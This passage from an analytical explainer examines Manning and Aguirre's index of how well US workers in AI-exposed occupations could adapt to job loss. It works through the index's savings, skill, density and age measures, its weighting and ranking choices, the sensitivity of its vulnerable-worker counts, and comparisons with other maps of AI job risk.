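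Manning and Aguirre convert each rating to a percentile. If writing scores 0.9 for an occupation, it is more important there than in the jobs held by about 90% of workers. An occupation's profile is the list of these numbers for all its skills. To compare two profiles, they use *cosine similarity*. They multiply the two numbers for each skill, add up the results, and divide by the length of each profile (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). The result is 1 if the two occupations have their skills in the same proportions, and it falls toward 0 as they have less in common.

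If there were only three skills, arithmetic, writing and moving heavy objects, a clerical occupation might have the profile (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) and another office job (0.8, 0.9, 0.3). Multiplying the two scores for each skill gives 0.72, 0.72 and 0.06, which add up to 1.50. The profiles have lengths of about 1.22 and 1.24, and dividing 1.50 by both gives 0.99. The same calculation for the clerical occupation and a warehouse job with the profile (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) gives 0.38.

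An occupation's transferability score, T, is the average of its similarities to other occupations, weighted by how many jobs each one offers and how fast BLS expects it to grow from 2024 to 2034:

Tᵢ = Σⱼ [Eⱼ × Sᵢⱼ × (1 + gⱼ)] ÷ Σⱼ [Eⱼ × (1 + gⱼ)]

Here i is the worker's current occupation, j is a possible destination, Eⱼ is the number of people employed in j, Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between i and j, and gⱼ is the projected growth rate of j. If the office job in the example employs 2 million people and will grow by 10%, its weight is 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. If the warehouse job employs 1 million and will shrink by 10%, its weight is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. So T = (2.2 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.38) ÷ 3.1, or about 0.81.

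Without the growth rates, T would be about 0.79. Even fairly large differences in projected growth therefore change the score only a little, which limits the effect of any errors in the projections.

Even unrelated occupations can look quite similar on this measure, because all the percentiles are positive. Two long profiles of random percentiles between 0 and 1 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so a T of 0.81 doesn't mean that 81% of a worker's skills carry over. The high baseline doesn't by itself distort the ranking, because the index uses only how occupations compare with one another, but fairly small differences in T can separate them.

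A more serious problem is that cosine similarity compares the proportions of skills, not their amounts. The profiles (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.4, 0.1) have a similarity of 1, although every skill is half as important in the second occupation. The similarity is also the same in both directions, so a move up counts as much as a move down. Neffke and colleagues' results suggest that these moves have very different consequences. An occupation could get a high T because its workers could easily move into large, growing and badly paid occupations.

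The formula also leaves out licenses and degrees. Some paralegals' skills may be close to those of lawyers, but they can't practice law without passing the bar exam. The formula counts the people already working in an occupation rather than its vacancies, and it ignores whether AI might also shrink the occupations workers would move into.

About 15% of occupations have no O\*NET skill ratings. Manning and Aguirre fill these gaps using k-nearest neighbors, which estimates the missing ratings from those of the most similar occupations. They also tried other O\*NET data and a measure of how diverse an occupation's skills are.

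Skill transferability has a correlation of only 0.23 with AI exposure, so workers in highly exposed occupations have just a modest advantage in transferable skills. Their advantage in savings is much larger.

### The local job market

A displaced accountant in a big city can apply to hundreds of employers without moving. In a small town there may be a dozen, and if none of them has an opening, she has to move, commute a long way or find a different kind of work.

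Manning and Aguirre cite studies suggesting that displaced workers fare better in larger or denser labor markets. Bleakley and Lin (2012) found that US workers who lost their jobs in plant closures were 3.3% less likely to switch occupations where the local density of workers was about 2.7 times as high, which suggests that more of them found work that used their existing skills. Moretti and Yi (2024) used administrative records of firm closures and found that people in larger labor markets had better chances of finding new work, especially college graduates and people with specialized skills.

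Athey and colleagues (2024) studied which workers in Sweden lose the most earnings after losing a job. Population density and age were among the most important predictors. People in sparsely populated areas lost considerably more than people in dense ones, even after the researchers controlled for many characteristics of the workers and their workplaces. The result may not carry over fully to the US, which supports unemployed people much less generously, but the American studies found a similar pattern.

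For this measure, Manning and Aguirre use 2023 employment data from Lightcast, a company that sells labor market data. They divide the total number of workers in each metropolitan or smaller urban area by its size in square miles and take the logarithm. Then they average the results for each occupation according to where its workers are:

density score = Σᵢ (share of the occupation's workers in area i) × log(all workers in area i ÷ square miles in area i)

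Suppose 60% of an occupation's workers are in a city with 1,000 workers per square mile, and 40% are in an area with 50. The score is 0.6 × 6.91 + 0.4 × 3.91 = 5.71, the same as if all of them were in areas with about 300 workers per square mile. An ordinary average of the two densities would be 620. Using logarithms prevents a few extremely dense places, such as New York, from dominating the score.

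The measure uses the density of all jobs, not just those in the worker's own occupation. An aerospace engineer may have better options in a medium-sized city with several aircraft manufacturers than in a much denser city with none, but the measure rates the denser city higher. Moretti and Yi found that specialized workers benefit most from large markets, which suggests that jobs in a worker's own field matter, though large cities also tend to have more of those jobs.

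These areas consist of whole counties, so an area that includes a large stretch of desert looks more sparsely populated than the city where most of its residents work. The calculation also leaves out rural areas, where employers are likely to be scarcest.

Most importantly, the index scores density by occupation, although density is a characteristic of places. Secretaries work almost everywhere, so their density score is an average over the whole country. The score separates occupations that cluster in big cities from those that don't, but it is a poor guide to how many employers are near a secretary in Laramie, Wyoming.

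Exposed occupations tend to cluster in dense areas, and the correlation of 0.43 is the second highest of the four, after savings. This doesn't seem to depend on Lightcast's data. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) rebuilds the index with public employment and land-area figures in place of the Lightcast measure. Across 388 occupations, the correlation between AI exposure and the complete index is 0.474, close to Manning and Aguirre's 0.502. The replication supports their calculations, but it uses the same four components, so it can't show whether they were the right ones to choose.

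Density may also help less if AI reduces demand for an occupation across the country. When one plant closes, its bookkeepers can apply to other firms nearby, but having many firms nearby helps less if they are all cutting back on bookkeepers too.

### What the index leaves out

Manning and Aguirre considered income, union representation and how routine a job is, but left them out of the main index. The Brookings summary explains that the data were too limited or it was unclear what these factors would add.

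High income, for example, could help or hurt workers who lose a job. People with high pay can save more, but the index already includes savings, and they lose more income if their next job pays an ordinary wage. Union membership could also help or hurt. Some union contracts give laid-off workers severance pay or the right to return when the employer hires again, but members who have to take a non-union job may face a larger pay cut.

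Of the factors left out of the adaptive capacity scores, routine work is the most directly relevant to clerical workers. If employers automate routine tasks in many occupations at once, people whose experience is mainly in those tasks may have fewer jobs to move to. Including routine work would probably lower the already low scores of many clerical occupations. Manning and Aguirre tested alternatives that include measures of routineness and report that high exposure and low adaptive capacity still coincide mostly in clerical jobs rather than professional ones.

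The index also doesn't measure how long people have worked for their employer, although Manning and Aguirre cite research showing that workers with more years in a job suffer larger losses, which can last up to 20 years. The share of workers over 55 only partly reflects time in a job.

The four measures also leave out some of what people lose with a job. Manning and colleagues mention the sense of meaning and identity that many people get from their work, and the insecurity that can follow a layoff. Even a person with ample savings and a new job at the same salary may be worse off in these ways.

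## How the four measures become one score

Savings are in dollars, density is in workers per square mile and age is a percentage, so Manning and Aguirre had to put the measures on a common scale before combining them. Their method draws on OECD and European Commission guidelines for composite indicators.

This example uses an invented occupation, records clerks, and invented workforce averages. The median records clerk has $3,000 in net liquid wealth, which has a natural logarithm of 8.0. The occupation has a skill transferability of 0.81 and a density score of 5.6, and 48% of its workers are 55 or older.

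Manning and Aguirre first trim extreme values. For each measure, they find the 1st and 99th percentiles, counting workers rather than occupations, and move any value outside that range to the nearer end of it. If the 99th percentile for the share of older workers is 40%, the records clerks' 48% becomes 40%. The occupation stays in the data, but its unusual value no longer stretches the scale for the others. Trimming probably matters most for savings, because an occupation whose median worker has no savings gets a value of 0, far below the 8.0 for $3,000.

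The next step is to turn each value into a *Z-score*, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.) The formula is

Z = (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

If the workforce average for savings is 9.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, records clerks, whose savings value is 8.0, score (8.0 − 9.5) ÷ 1.5 = −1.0. The study weights the averages by employment, so the 2.5 million general office clerks count 500 times as much as the 5,000 door-to-door sales workers and street vendors.

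For age, Manning and Aguirre reverse the sign, since an older workforce is supposed to lower the score.

| Measure | Value after trimming | Workforce average | Standard deviation | Z-score | Z-score after reversing age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savings (log) | 8.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Skill transferability | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.02 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Density (log) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
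| Share aged 55 or older | 40% | 24% | 8 points | +2.0 | −2.0 |

The average of the last column is −0.5. With the original 48%, the age score would have been −3.0 and the average −0.75.

The last step turns this average into a rank. The study's sample has about 145 million workers. If 26 million of them work in occupations with an average below the records clerks' −0.5, records clerks score 26 ÷ 145 = 0.18, or 18 out of 100.

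Because the method takes a simple average, a strength on one measure can offset a weakness on another. Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisors have high savings, for example, but Manning and Aguirre report that they rank only moderately among highly exposed occupations because their skills are relatively specialized or their workforces are older. One standard deviation more savings always makes up for one standard deviation less skill transferability, even though a bookkeeper with a year's expenses saved may still be unable to find work as a bookkeeper.

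### What a rank leaves out

Secretaries score 14 and receptionists score 30, which means that about 16% of workers are in occupations that rank between them. It doesn't mean that receptionists are twice as adaptable, because the final ranking would be the same whether the averages behind the two scores were close together or far apart.

Equal gaps in rank can also reflect very different gaps in the underlying averages, because occupations usually cluster in the middle of a distribution. If the averages follow a bell curve, the 11 points between door-to-door sales workers (3) and secretaries (14) represent a difference almost three times as large as the 11 points between scores of 45 and 56.

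If an occupation scores 75, then 75% of workers are in occupations with a lower average. Some of those workers may still be at least as adaptable as the average worker in the occupation that scored 75.

Because the score is a ranking, about a quarter of the workforce is always in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. If every worker became more adaptable by the same amount, the study would still find 6.1 million vulnerable workers. The number would fall only if workers in the highly exposed, low-ranked occupations became more adaptable relative to everyone else, or if their occupations dropped out of the top quarter for exposure.

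So the count is a poor way to track progress. A program that helped only warehouse workers could even raise the count by pushing some clerical occupations into the bottom quarter. Researchers would instead need a fixed standard, such as enough savings to cover three months of expenses.

### Where the correlation of 0.50 comes from

The study's main statistical result is a correlation of 0.502 between AI exposure and adaptive capacity. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Exposure therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in adaptive capacity between occupations (0.502 squared is 0.25).

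Manning and Aguirre don't break this number down by measure, but they publish all the correlations needed to do so. The calculation below uses the average Z-scores, before the conversion to ranks.

Exposure has a correlation of 0.591 with savings, 0.426 with density, 0.227 with skill transferability and 0.152 with the share of older workers. The last of these gets a minus sign because the index reverses age. The correlation between exposure and the average of the four Z-scores is the sum of these numbers divided by the standard deviation of the four Z-scores' sum:

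r = (0.227 + 0.591 + 0.426 − 0.152) ÷ √4.776 = 1.092 ÷ 2.185 ≈ 0.50

The 4.776 is the sum of the four Z-scores' variances, which are 1 each, plus twice the sum of the correlations between each pair of measures. Correlations that involve age again get a minus sign, so the total is 4 + 2 × (0.360 + 0.355 + 0.126 − 0.253 − 0.092 − 0.108) = 4.776.

The result matches the published figure almost exactly, so converting the averages to ranks seems to make little difference to the correlation. The same method can also be applied to fewer measures.

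| Measures in the average | Correlation with AI exposure |
| --- | --- |
| All four | 0.50 |
| Without savings | 0.30 |
| Without density | 0.38 |
| Without skill transferability | 0.50 |
| Without age | 0.57 |
| Savings alone | 0.59 |
| Skill transferability and age alone | 0.06 |

Leaving out savings changes the result most. Exposure would then account for only about 9% of the variation in adaptive capacity, instead of 25%. Leaving out skills changes almost nothing, because it shrinks both the top and the bottom of the fraction above by about 21%.

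Surprisingly, the last row shows that highly exposed workers have almost no advantage over other workers on skill transferability and age alone. Their skills are slightly more transferable than average, but they are also slightly older. Manning and Aguirre describe these two measures as the main influences on how much of a worker's know-how goes to waste after a job loss. Nearly all of highly exposed workers' advantage comes from having more money and living in denser places.

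This matters for how people describe the finding. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *See which jobs are most threatened by AI* (2026), apparently a reprint of the Post's article, the researchers concluded that many of the people most at risk "are also the best placed to find new jobs". The article later includes the researchers' caution that it's hard to assess people's chances of finding other work.

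Savings contribute the most to the correlation, but they mainly help people pay their bills while they look for work, and have the weakest link to finding a better job. It would be fair to describe highly exposed workers as "better placed to get through a job loss", but "best placed to find new jobs" goes too far, because without savings the correlation is only 0.30, and most of that comes from density.

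The stronger phrase might be defensible if savings indicate good job prospects, even without causing them. Workers in occupations with high savings tend to be well paid, and they may have professional contacts or other advantages that employers value but the index doesn't measure. Showing this would require data on displaced workers, and Manning and Aguirre don't claim to have shown it.

The correlations also can't show how many of the 26.5 million workers in the upper half would stay there if the index left out savings, because that depends on where each occupation falls. The number would probably be lower, but still more than half of highly exposed workers.

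### Should the four measures count equally?

Manning and Aguirre give each measure the same weight. They say that equal weights are simple and transparent, are used in similar policy indices, and let them avoid taking a position on how much each measure contributes. They acknowledge that the four may not contribute equally to the harm displacement causes workers.

The four measures have equal weights, but age affects an occupation's score and final rank much less than the other three do. Based on the published correlations, savings, skills and density each account for roughly 30% of the variation in the average Z-score, while age accounts for only about 11%. Occupations with older workforces tend to have more savings, more transferable skills and denser locations, and these advantages often offset the penalty for age.

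Papanikolaou wanted the weights to reflect how much each characteristic helps people withstand displacement. The draft he read used either a plain average or *principal components analysis* (PCA), a statistical method that weights several measures so that their combination captures as much of their variation as possible. He objected that PCA bases the weights on which measures move together. Two measures could move together across occupations and still have little to do with how people fare after a layoff.

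In the published correlations, the share of older workers rises with savings, skills and density. An index based on the first component of a PCA of these four measures would therefore count an older workforce as an advantage. Savings would get the largest weight, density and skills about three quarters as much, and the share of older workers about 0.6 times as much, with the wrong sign. The correlation with exposure would rise to about 0.57, but partly because of this mistake. Manning and Aguirre put their PCA results in an online appendix, and they don't explain in the main paper how they handled age in that version.

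Another option is to ask experts to set the weights. In the *Delphi* method, which Manning and Aguirre mention, panelists give their judgments separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own over several rounds. This would use what labor economists know about layoffs, but the weights would depend on who was on the panel, and experts might disagree about whether savings or skills matter more.

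Researchers could come closest to what Papanikolaou wants by estimating the weights from records of people who lost their jobs. Manning and Aguirre think methods such as *causal forests* could provide weights for some of their factors. This machine-learning method repeatedly divides workers into groups to find the characteristics that best separate large effects of job loss from small ones. Athey and colleagues used it in the Swedish study that found density and age were among the most important predictors of lost earnings.

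It isn't clear what weights the Swedish results would imply for the US. As an illustration, doubling the weights on both age and density would lower the correlation with exposure from 0.50 to 0.42, and doubling only the weight on age would lower it to 0.36.

Weights would also be hard to derive from existing studies, because the studies measure different outcomes. The research on age that Manning and Aguirre cite includes effects on the chance of reemployment. Their evidence on skills concerns earnings losses, one of their main studies on density measures whether people change occupations, and the best evidence on savings concerns household spending. There is no simple way to convert a 16-point gap in reemployment and a 3.3% drop in occupation switching into weights on the same scale.

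The right weights depend on which harm the index is supposed to measure, so even perfect data wouldn't settle them. Savings should probably get a weight close to zero if the harm is lower pay in the next job, but they should get a large weight if it is falling behind on rent during the search. Papanikolaou is right that evidence should guide the weights, but someone has to choose the harm first.

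The simplest solution might be to publish two scores. One would combine skills, age and density to indicate how hard it might be to find comparable work. The other would use savings to indicate how well people could cope while they looked. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that a single index loses information about its separate components. Two scores would also be more useful to a government agency, since a secretary with few savings and good job prospects needs different help from one with ample savings and poor prospects.

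### How stable the results are

Manning and Aguirre tried different measures of skills, age and routine work, different ways of standardizing and combining the components, and versions with and without density. They report that the findings are "largely robust", with the correlation still positive and vulnerable workers still mostly in clerical rather than professional jobs. The main paper gives no figures for these versions and refers readers to the online appendix. Its list of checks doesn't include a version without savings, which would have been the most informative.

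The claim that the correlation stays positive is credible because three of the four measures rise with exposure and age offsets them only weakly. With equal weights on the other three, age would need about eight times the weight of each to eliminate the correlation. The open-data replication, *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability*, found a similar correlation with a different source for density. The size of the correlation is much less certain than its direction because it changes when savings or density is left out.

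Scores for individual occupations are even more sensitive to how the index is computed, as Manning and colleagues warn in the Brookings summary, and the count of vulnerable workers depends on those scores. In the book chapter version of the study, Manning and Aguirre cover 300 occupations instead of 356. In that version, 23.9 million of the 34.7 million highly exposed workers (69%) are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, close to the 71% in the January paper. But the vulnerable group is only 2.5% of the workforce in the sample, compared with 4.2% in the January paper. The chapter's abstract doesn't explain the difference, which could come from the choice of occupations, the data or the formula.

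The count of vulnerable workers is especially sensitive to small changes in the index because several large occupations score near the cutoff of 25. General office clerks score 22, medical secretaries 23 and insurance sales agents 24. Together they employ 3.8 million people, 62% of the vulnerable group. If such changes moved all three above 25, the count would fall to 2.3 million, unless other highly exposed occupations took their place. Receptionists, insurance claims clerks, tax preparers, and interpreters and translators score just above the cutoff, at 29 or 30, and employ another 1.3 million.

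A continuous measure would avoid such jumps, and the paper contains one. To shade the dots on a chart, Manning and Aguirre calculate a "vulnerability score" for each occupation:

vulnerability = √((1 − adaptive capacity) × AI exposure)

Secretaries get √(0.86 × 0.59) = 0.71 and general office clerks get √(0.78 × 0.50) = 0.62. Interpreters and translators get √(0.71 × 0.82) = 0.76, which is higher than the score of any occupation the study counts as vulnerable. Their adaptive capacity score is a few points too high for them to be in that group, but their very high exposure outweighs this in the formula. Manning and Aguirre use the formula only for the chart, and it has problems of its own, since it multiplies a rank by a rating of tasks. But it changes which occupations appear to deserve the most concern, using the same data.

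## Which occupations and places combine high exposure with low adaptability

Manning and Aguirre found that 71% of highly exposed workers were in the upper half for adaptability and 16% were in the bottom quarter. If exposure and adaptability were unrelated, those shares would be 50% and 25%.

The paper also lists the highly exposed occupations with the lowest scores and how many people work in each. Adding up those numbers, which the paper doesn't do, gives a more detailed picture:

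| Adaptive capacity score | Highly exposed workers | Number expected if exposure and adaptability were unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | 5,000 | 3.7 million |
| 11–20 | 2.3 million | 3.7 million |
| 21–25 | 3.8 million | 1.9 million |
| 26–30 | 1.3 million | 1.9 million |
| 31–50 | 3.2 million | 7.4 million |
| 51–100 | 26.5 million | 18.6 million |

The only highly exposed workers in the bottom tenth for adaptability are 5,000 door-to-door sales workers and street vendors. Highly exposed workers are also scarce in the rest of the lower half, except at adaptability scores from 21 to 25, where there are twice as many as expected. This is mostly because the study gives all 2.5 million general office clerks a score of 22. As a result, most of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers are near the top of the bottom quarter.

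Most workers with low adaptability are not highly exposed. Of the roughly 36 million people in the bottom quarter for adaptability, about 30 million work in occupations that are less exposed to AI. They would still find it harder than most workers to recover if they lost their jobs for some other reason. Low exposure combined with high adaptability is most common in skilled manual work. Manning and Aguirre's examples include electricians and firefighters.

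### Web designers and secretaries

These are some of the highly exposed occupations:

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37 | 155,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
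| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

Web designers have a higher exposure than secretaries, but about 86% of the workforce ranks between the two for adaptability.

Exposure is an equally poor guide to adaptability in the wider groups. Average exposure, weighted by employment, is 57% for the 15 highly exposed occupations with the highest adaptability and 55% for the vulnerable occupations.

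The study's scores suggest that the average web designer would have an easier time than the average secretary after a similar job loss. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote, "Most web designers will be fine. Many secretaries will not," but the study supports neither claim because its scores are only relative.

There are also about 15 secretaries for every web designer, so if 7% of secretaries lost their jobs, that would be more people than all the web designers in the country.

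The main paper doesn't break down each occupation's score into savings, skills, density and age, so we can't tell from it why secretaries score so low. In the Brookings summary, Manning and colleagues say many vulnerable workers have modest savings and skills that don't transfer well. But they list the causes as limited savings, advanced age, few local opportunities "and/or" narrow skills, so two occupations could have similar scores for quite different reasons.

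Occupations with similar titles can also differ in adaptability. Ordinary secretaries score 14, medical secretaries 23 and legal secretaries 37. Legal secretaries have the highest exposure of the three but are not in the vulnerable group. Executive secretaries aren't on the paper's list of the 15 highly exposed occupations with the lowest scores, so either their exposure is below the 46% cutoff or they score at least 37.

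About 5.5 million of the 17.8 million people in administrative support, or 31%, are in vulnerable occupations. Administrative support workers have an average exposure of 52.5%, the highest of any major occupational group, and an average adaptive capacity of 36. The 56.9 million people in professional and managerial occupations have an average adaptive capacity of 73 and an average exposure of 40%, which is below the cutoff for high exposure.

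### Ten occupations make up the 6.1 million

Only ten occupations are in both the top quarter for exposure and the bottom quarter for adaptability. Six are clerical:

- general office clerks
- secretaries
- medical secretaries
- court, municipal and license clerks
- payroll and timekeeping clerks
- eligibility interviewers, who decide whether people qualify for government programs

The other four are insurance sales agents, property appraisers, tax examiners and collectors, and door-to-door sellers and vendors. Fewer than 600,000 people work in these four occupations combined.

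General office clerks and secretaries account for 4.2 million, or 69%, of the 6.1 million workers with high exposure and low adaptability. Adding medical secretaries raises the share to 82%. The 26.5 million highly exposed workers in the upper half for adaptability are spread across many more occupations. The 15 top-scoring occupations employ only 3.1 million of them, or 12%.

The 6.1 million total is therefore less reliable than the 26.5 million. It could fall by two fifths if the study is wrong about general office clerks, while errors in one or two professional occupations would barely change the larger total.

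Office clerks are close to the cutoffs for both exposure and adaptive capacity. Their exposure is 50%, only four points above the cutoff. In an occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, changing one task's label from E1 (direct exposure) to E0 (no exposure) lowers the exposure score by five points. If office clerks had 20 such tasks, a single disagreement between raters could take all 2.5 million of them out of the vulnerable group.

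Other cutoffs would give very different totals:

| Definition of vulnerable | Workers |
| --- | --- |
| Exposure of at least 46%, adaptive capacity of 20 or less | 2.3 million |
| Exposure of at least 51%, adaptive capacity below 25 | 3.4 million |
| Exposure of at least 46%, adaptive capacity below 25 (the study's definition) | 6.1 million |
| Exposure of at least 46%, adaptive capacity of 30 or less | 7.4 million |

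Receptionists, who score 30, make up most of the difference between the last two rows.

The Brookings summary blurs this boundary. Manning and colleagues' list of vulnerable occupations contains the 15 highly exposed occupations with the lowest scores, five of which are not in the bottom quarter. Some of the largest on the list are office clerks, secretaries, receptionists and medical secretaries. Those four employ 6.0 million people, close to the 6.1 million, but the two groups differ because receptionists are not in the bottom quarter.

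### The two versions of the count

Subtracting the published totals from one another shows how the book chapter's lower count of vulnerable workers differs from the one in the January working paper:

| | January working paper | Book chapter abstract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occupations | 356 | 300 |
| Share of the US workforce covered | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| Highly exposed workers | 37.1 million | 34.7 million |
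| In the upper half for adaptability | 26.5 million | 23.9 million |
| Below the median but not vulnerable | 4.5 million | 7.5 million |
| Vulnerable | 6.1 million | 3.3 million |

The number of highly exposed workers below the median is nearly the same in both versions, at 10.6 million and 10.8 million. The January paper has 2.8 million more in the vulnerable group and 3.0 million fewer just above it. The 56 extra occupations could have produced this pattern only by coincidence. More likely, occupations employing roughly 3 million people were just below the line for low adaptability in the January paper and just above it in the other version.

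General office clerks alone would account for most of that. But the chapter's abstract doesn't list the vulnerable occupations, so it doesn't show whether clerks were the ones that moved.

The abstract also doesn't define "low adaptive capacity" as the bottom quarter, so the chapter might use a different adaptability cutoff. But no adaptability cutoff gives 3.3 million with the January scores, because adding office clerks to the occupations below them on the January list raises the total from 2.3 million to 4.8 million. The scores, the exposure cutoff or the data must also differ.

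It is unclear which version came first, though some signs suggest the 300-occupation abstract is older. The January abstract is nearly identical but more cautious. For example, it has "low expected adaptive capacity" where the 300-occupation abstract has "low adaptive capacity". NBER has also posted the 300-occupation abstract at a web address with an older title for the study. But the book containing Manning and Aguirre's chapter came out in 2026, and authors often revise a chapter after circulating it as a working paper.

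The 300-occupation abstract doesn't quite match the September 2025 draft either. Papanikolaou wrote that the vulnerable workers in that draft were concentrated in customer service, administrative and clerical jobs, but the abstract doesn't mention customer service. Customer service representatives are also missing from the January list of 15, so by then they had either an exposure below 46% or an adaptability score of at least 37. There may have been three versions of the results, each with a different vulnerable group.

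The January count is the better one to use because readers can see which occupations it includes, but the book version weakens one of the January paper's findings. Manning and Aguirre say that high exposure splits into professional jobs with high adaptability and clerical jobs with low adaptability. In the January figures, the bottom quarter for adaptability has more highly exposed workers than the quarter above it. In the book version, the bottom quarter has fewer than half as many as the quarter above. The two versions therefore differ on whether highly exposed workers with below-median adaptability are clustered at the bottom.

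### College towns and state capitals

Manning and Aguirre also mapped where vulnerable workers are. They used Lightcast's job data to calculate the share of workers in the vulnerable occupations in each of 927 metropolitan and micropolitan areas. (A micropolitan area is centered on a smaller town.)

The highest shares are in three kinds of places:

- college towns, such as Laramie, Wyoming; Huntsville, Texas; and Stillwater, Oklahoma
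- state capitals, such as Springfield, Illinois; Carson City, Nevada; and Frankfort, Kentucky
- small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma

Universities, state governments and regional service centers need many administrative staff, and in a small place those staff are a large part of the workforce. In technology hubs, the share of workers with high exposure and low adaptability is below the 3.9% average, at 2.9% in San Jose, 3.1% in Seattle and 3.4% in San Francisco.

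These differences are small, because every area has offices that employ people to keep records and answer mail. The share ranges from 2.4% to 6.9% across all areas, but it is between 3.1% and 5.2% in 90% of them. In a town with 20,000 workers, the narrower range would be 620 to 1,040 people.

State shares are also close together. *Job Vulnerabilities to AI* (Meador, 2026) reports from the study's appendix that Oklahoma has 84,274 vulnerable workers, or 4.4% of its workforce. That share ranks among the ten highest of any state, though the share in the national sample is 4.2%.

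Large cities have the largest numbers of vulnerable workers. A metropolitan area with a million workers and San Jose's share of 2.9% would have 29,000 of them. A town with 20,000 workers and the highest share in the country, 6.9%, would have 1,380. So a program that served only the areas with the highest percentages would miss most of these workers.

The average of 3.9% is also lower than the national figure of 4.2%. Manning and Aguirre say in a footnote that this may be because the map excludes rural areas and smaller metros, but that probably doesn't fully explain the gap. If a tenth of US workers are outside the mapped areas and the 3.9% is weighted by employment, about 6.9% of those workers would have to be in vulnerable occupations for the national share to reach 4.2%. That is as high as the share in the highest-ranked area on the map. Some of the gap may come from the denominator, since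 the 6.1 million are 4.2% of workers in the 356 occupations but only about 4.0% of all workers.

### What the map doesn't measure

Because each occupation has a single national score, the only thing that varies on the map is the mix of jobs.

Manning and Aguirre say that the low shares in technology hubs reflect "workforces with higher savings and more diverse skill portfolios". San Jose does have many workers in occupations whose members tend to have savings nationally, but the study didn't measure savings in San Jose itself. A secretary there may have the same savings as one in Stillwater but pay much higher rent.

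Using local data could change the map considerably. The study's evidence suggests that displaced workers do better in dense job markets, so a clerk in a small college town probably has worse prospects than the national score implies. If the university is the main employer of clerical workers and cuts many of them at once, they will also compete with one another for the few openings elsewhere in town. San Jose's clerks have more employers to apply to, which would widen the gap between the two places, but their savings may run out sooner, which would narrow it.

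### Why another map puts San Jose at the top

In March 2026, Digital Planet, a research center at Tufts University, published *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, which estimates how many jobs AI could eliminate in each area. Its map looks almost like the reverse of Manning and Aguirre's. As a share of local employment, the projected losses are highest in San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco and Seattle.

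The two maps differ in their results but were made in similar ways. Like Manning and Aguirre, the Tufts researchers give each occupation a single national number and apply it to local employment, as described in Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology*. Manning and Aguirre count every worker in the ten vulnerable occupations and nobody else. Digital Planet multiplies the number of workers in each occupation by the percentage of those jobs it expects AI to eliminate, which is 55% for both computer programmers and web designers.

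Digital Planet arrives at those percentages in several steps:

1. It uses data on how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to estimate how much AI is already automating each kind of work. It assumes that the most automated kind is 25% automated.
2. It moves every task forward along the same S-shaped curve. A task that is 1% automated today becomes 60% automated, and one that is 10% automated becomes 94% automated.
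3. It calculates how much work would be left in each occupation and how much expertise that work would require. Less work lowers demand for workers. If the remaining work needs less expertise, more people are qualified to do it, which partly offsets the loss of jobs.
4. It converts these changes into job losses using relationships that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson found in past decades, and then reduces the losses for physical jobs.

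The two methods can rank the same places in opposite orders. As a simplified example, suppose a technology city and a college town differ only in how many programmers and secretaries they have. The 55% loss for programmers is Digital Planet's estimate, and the other numbers are invented.

| Per 1,000 workers | Technology city | College town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmers | 50 | 10 |
| Secretaries | 30 | 60 |
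| Jobs lost if AI eliminates 55% of programmers' jobs and 10% of secretaries' | 30.5 | 11.5 |
| Workers in vulnerable occupations, by Manning and Aguirre's definition | 30 | 60 |

The city loses more than twice as many jobs as the town. But six of every 1,000 workers in the town are secretaries who lose their jobs, compared with three in the city, and secretaries would probably find it harder to recover.

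The two maps are compatible, since Digital Planet estimates where jobs will disappear, while Manning and Aguirre show where more workers would struggle if they lost their jobs. The difference is easy to miss because both use the word "vulnerable". For Digital Planet, a vulnerable job is one that AI is likely to eliminate, and its calculation doesn't include workers' savings, age or ability to change occupations. It notes that clerical and administrative workers may have a harder time after losing a job, but this doesn't affect its map.

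Digital Planet estimates how many jobs AI will eliminate, a question Manning and Aguirre declined to answer, and its estimates are uncertain. Its middle estimate is 9.3 million jobs in the next two to five years, but the range is 2.7 million to 19.5 million. Even the time frame is hard to justify, because the methodology says there is no set conversion between steps along the curve and years. The researchers also chose both the 25% starting point and how far to move along the curve. The estimates leave out any new jobs that AI creates. The Fletcher School's announcement, *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*, says the index measures "actual vulnerability to job loss", which is too strong for a projection with this many assumptions.

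The ranking of cities is probably more reliable than the estimated number of jobs. Changing the starting point or the distance along the curve would raise or lower the estimates everywhere, and cities with many programmers and analysts would probably still rank near the top. But the ranking depends on who uses Claude and Copilot. If programmers use these tools unusually heavily, the method will tend to assign high risk to the places where programmers live.

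A third map, from Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site Indeed's research arm, uses the skills listed in local job postings to measure only how much AI could change the work. Tech-heavy areas again score high because software development is among the most exposed fields. Scores range from about 40 to 60, with an average of 44. The map's agreement with the Tufts map suggests that San Jose ranks low on Manning and Aguirre's map because of its workers' adaptability scores, not because AI affects the area less. Manning and colleagues make the same point in the Brookings summary, naming San Jose and Seattle as places with large concentrations of workers who are both highly exposed and highly adaptable.

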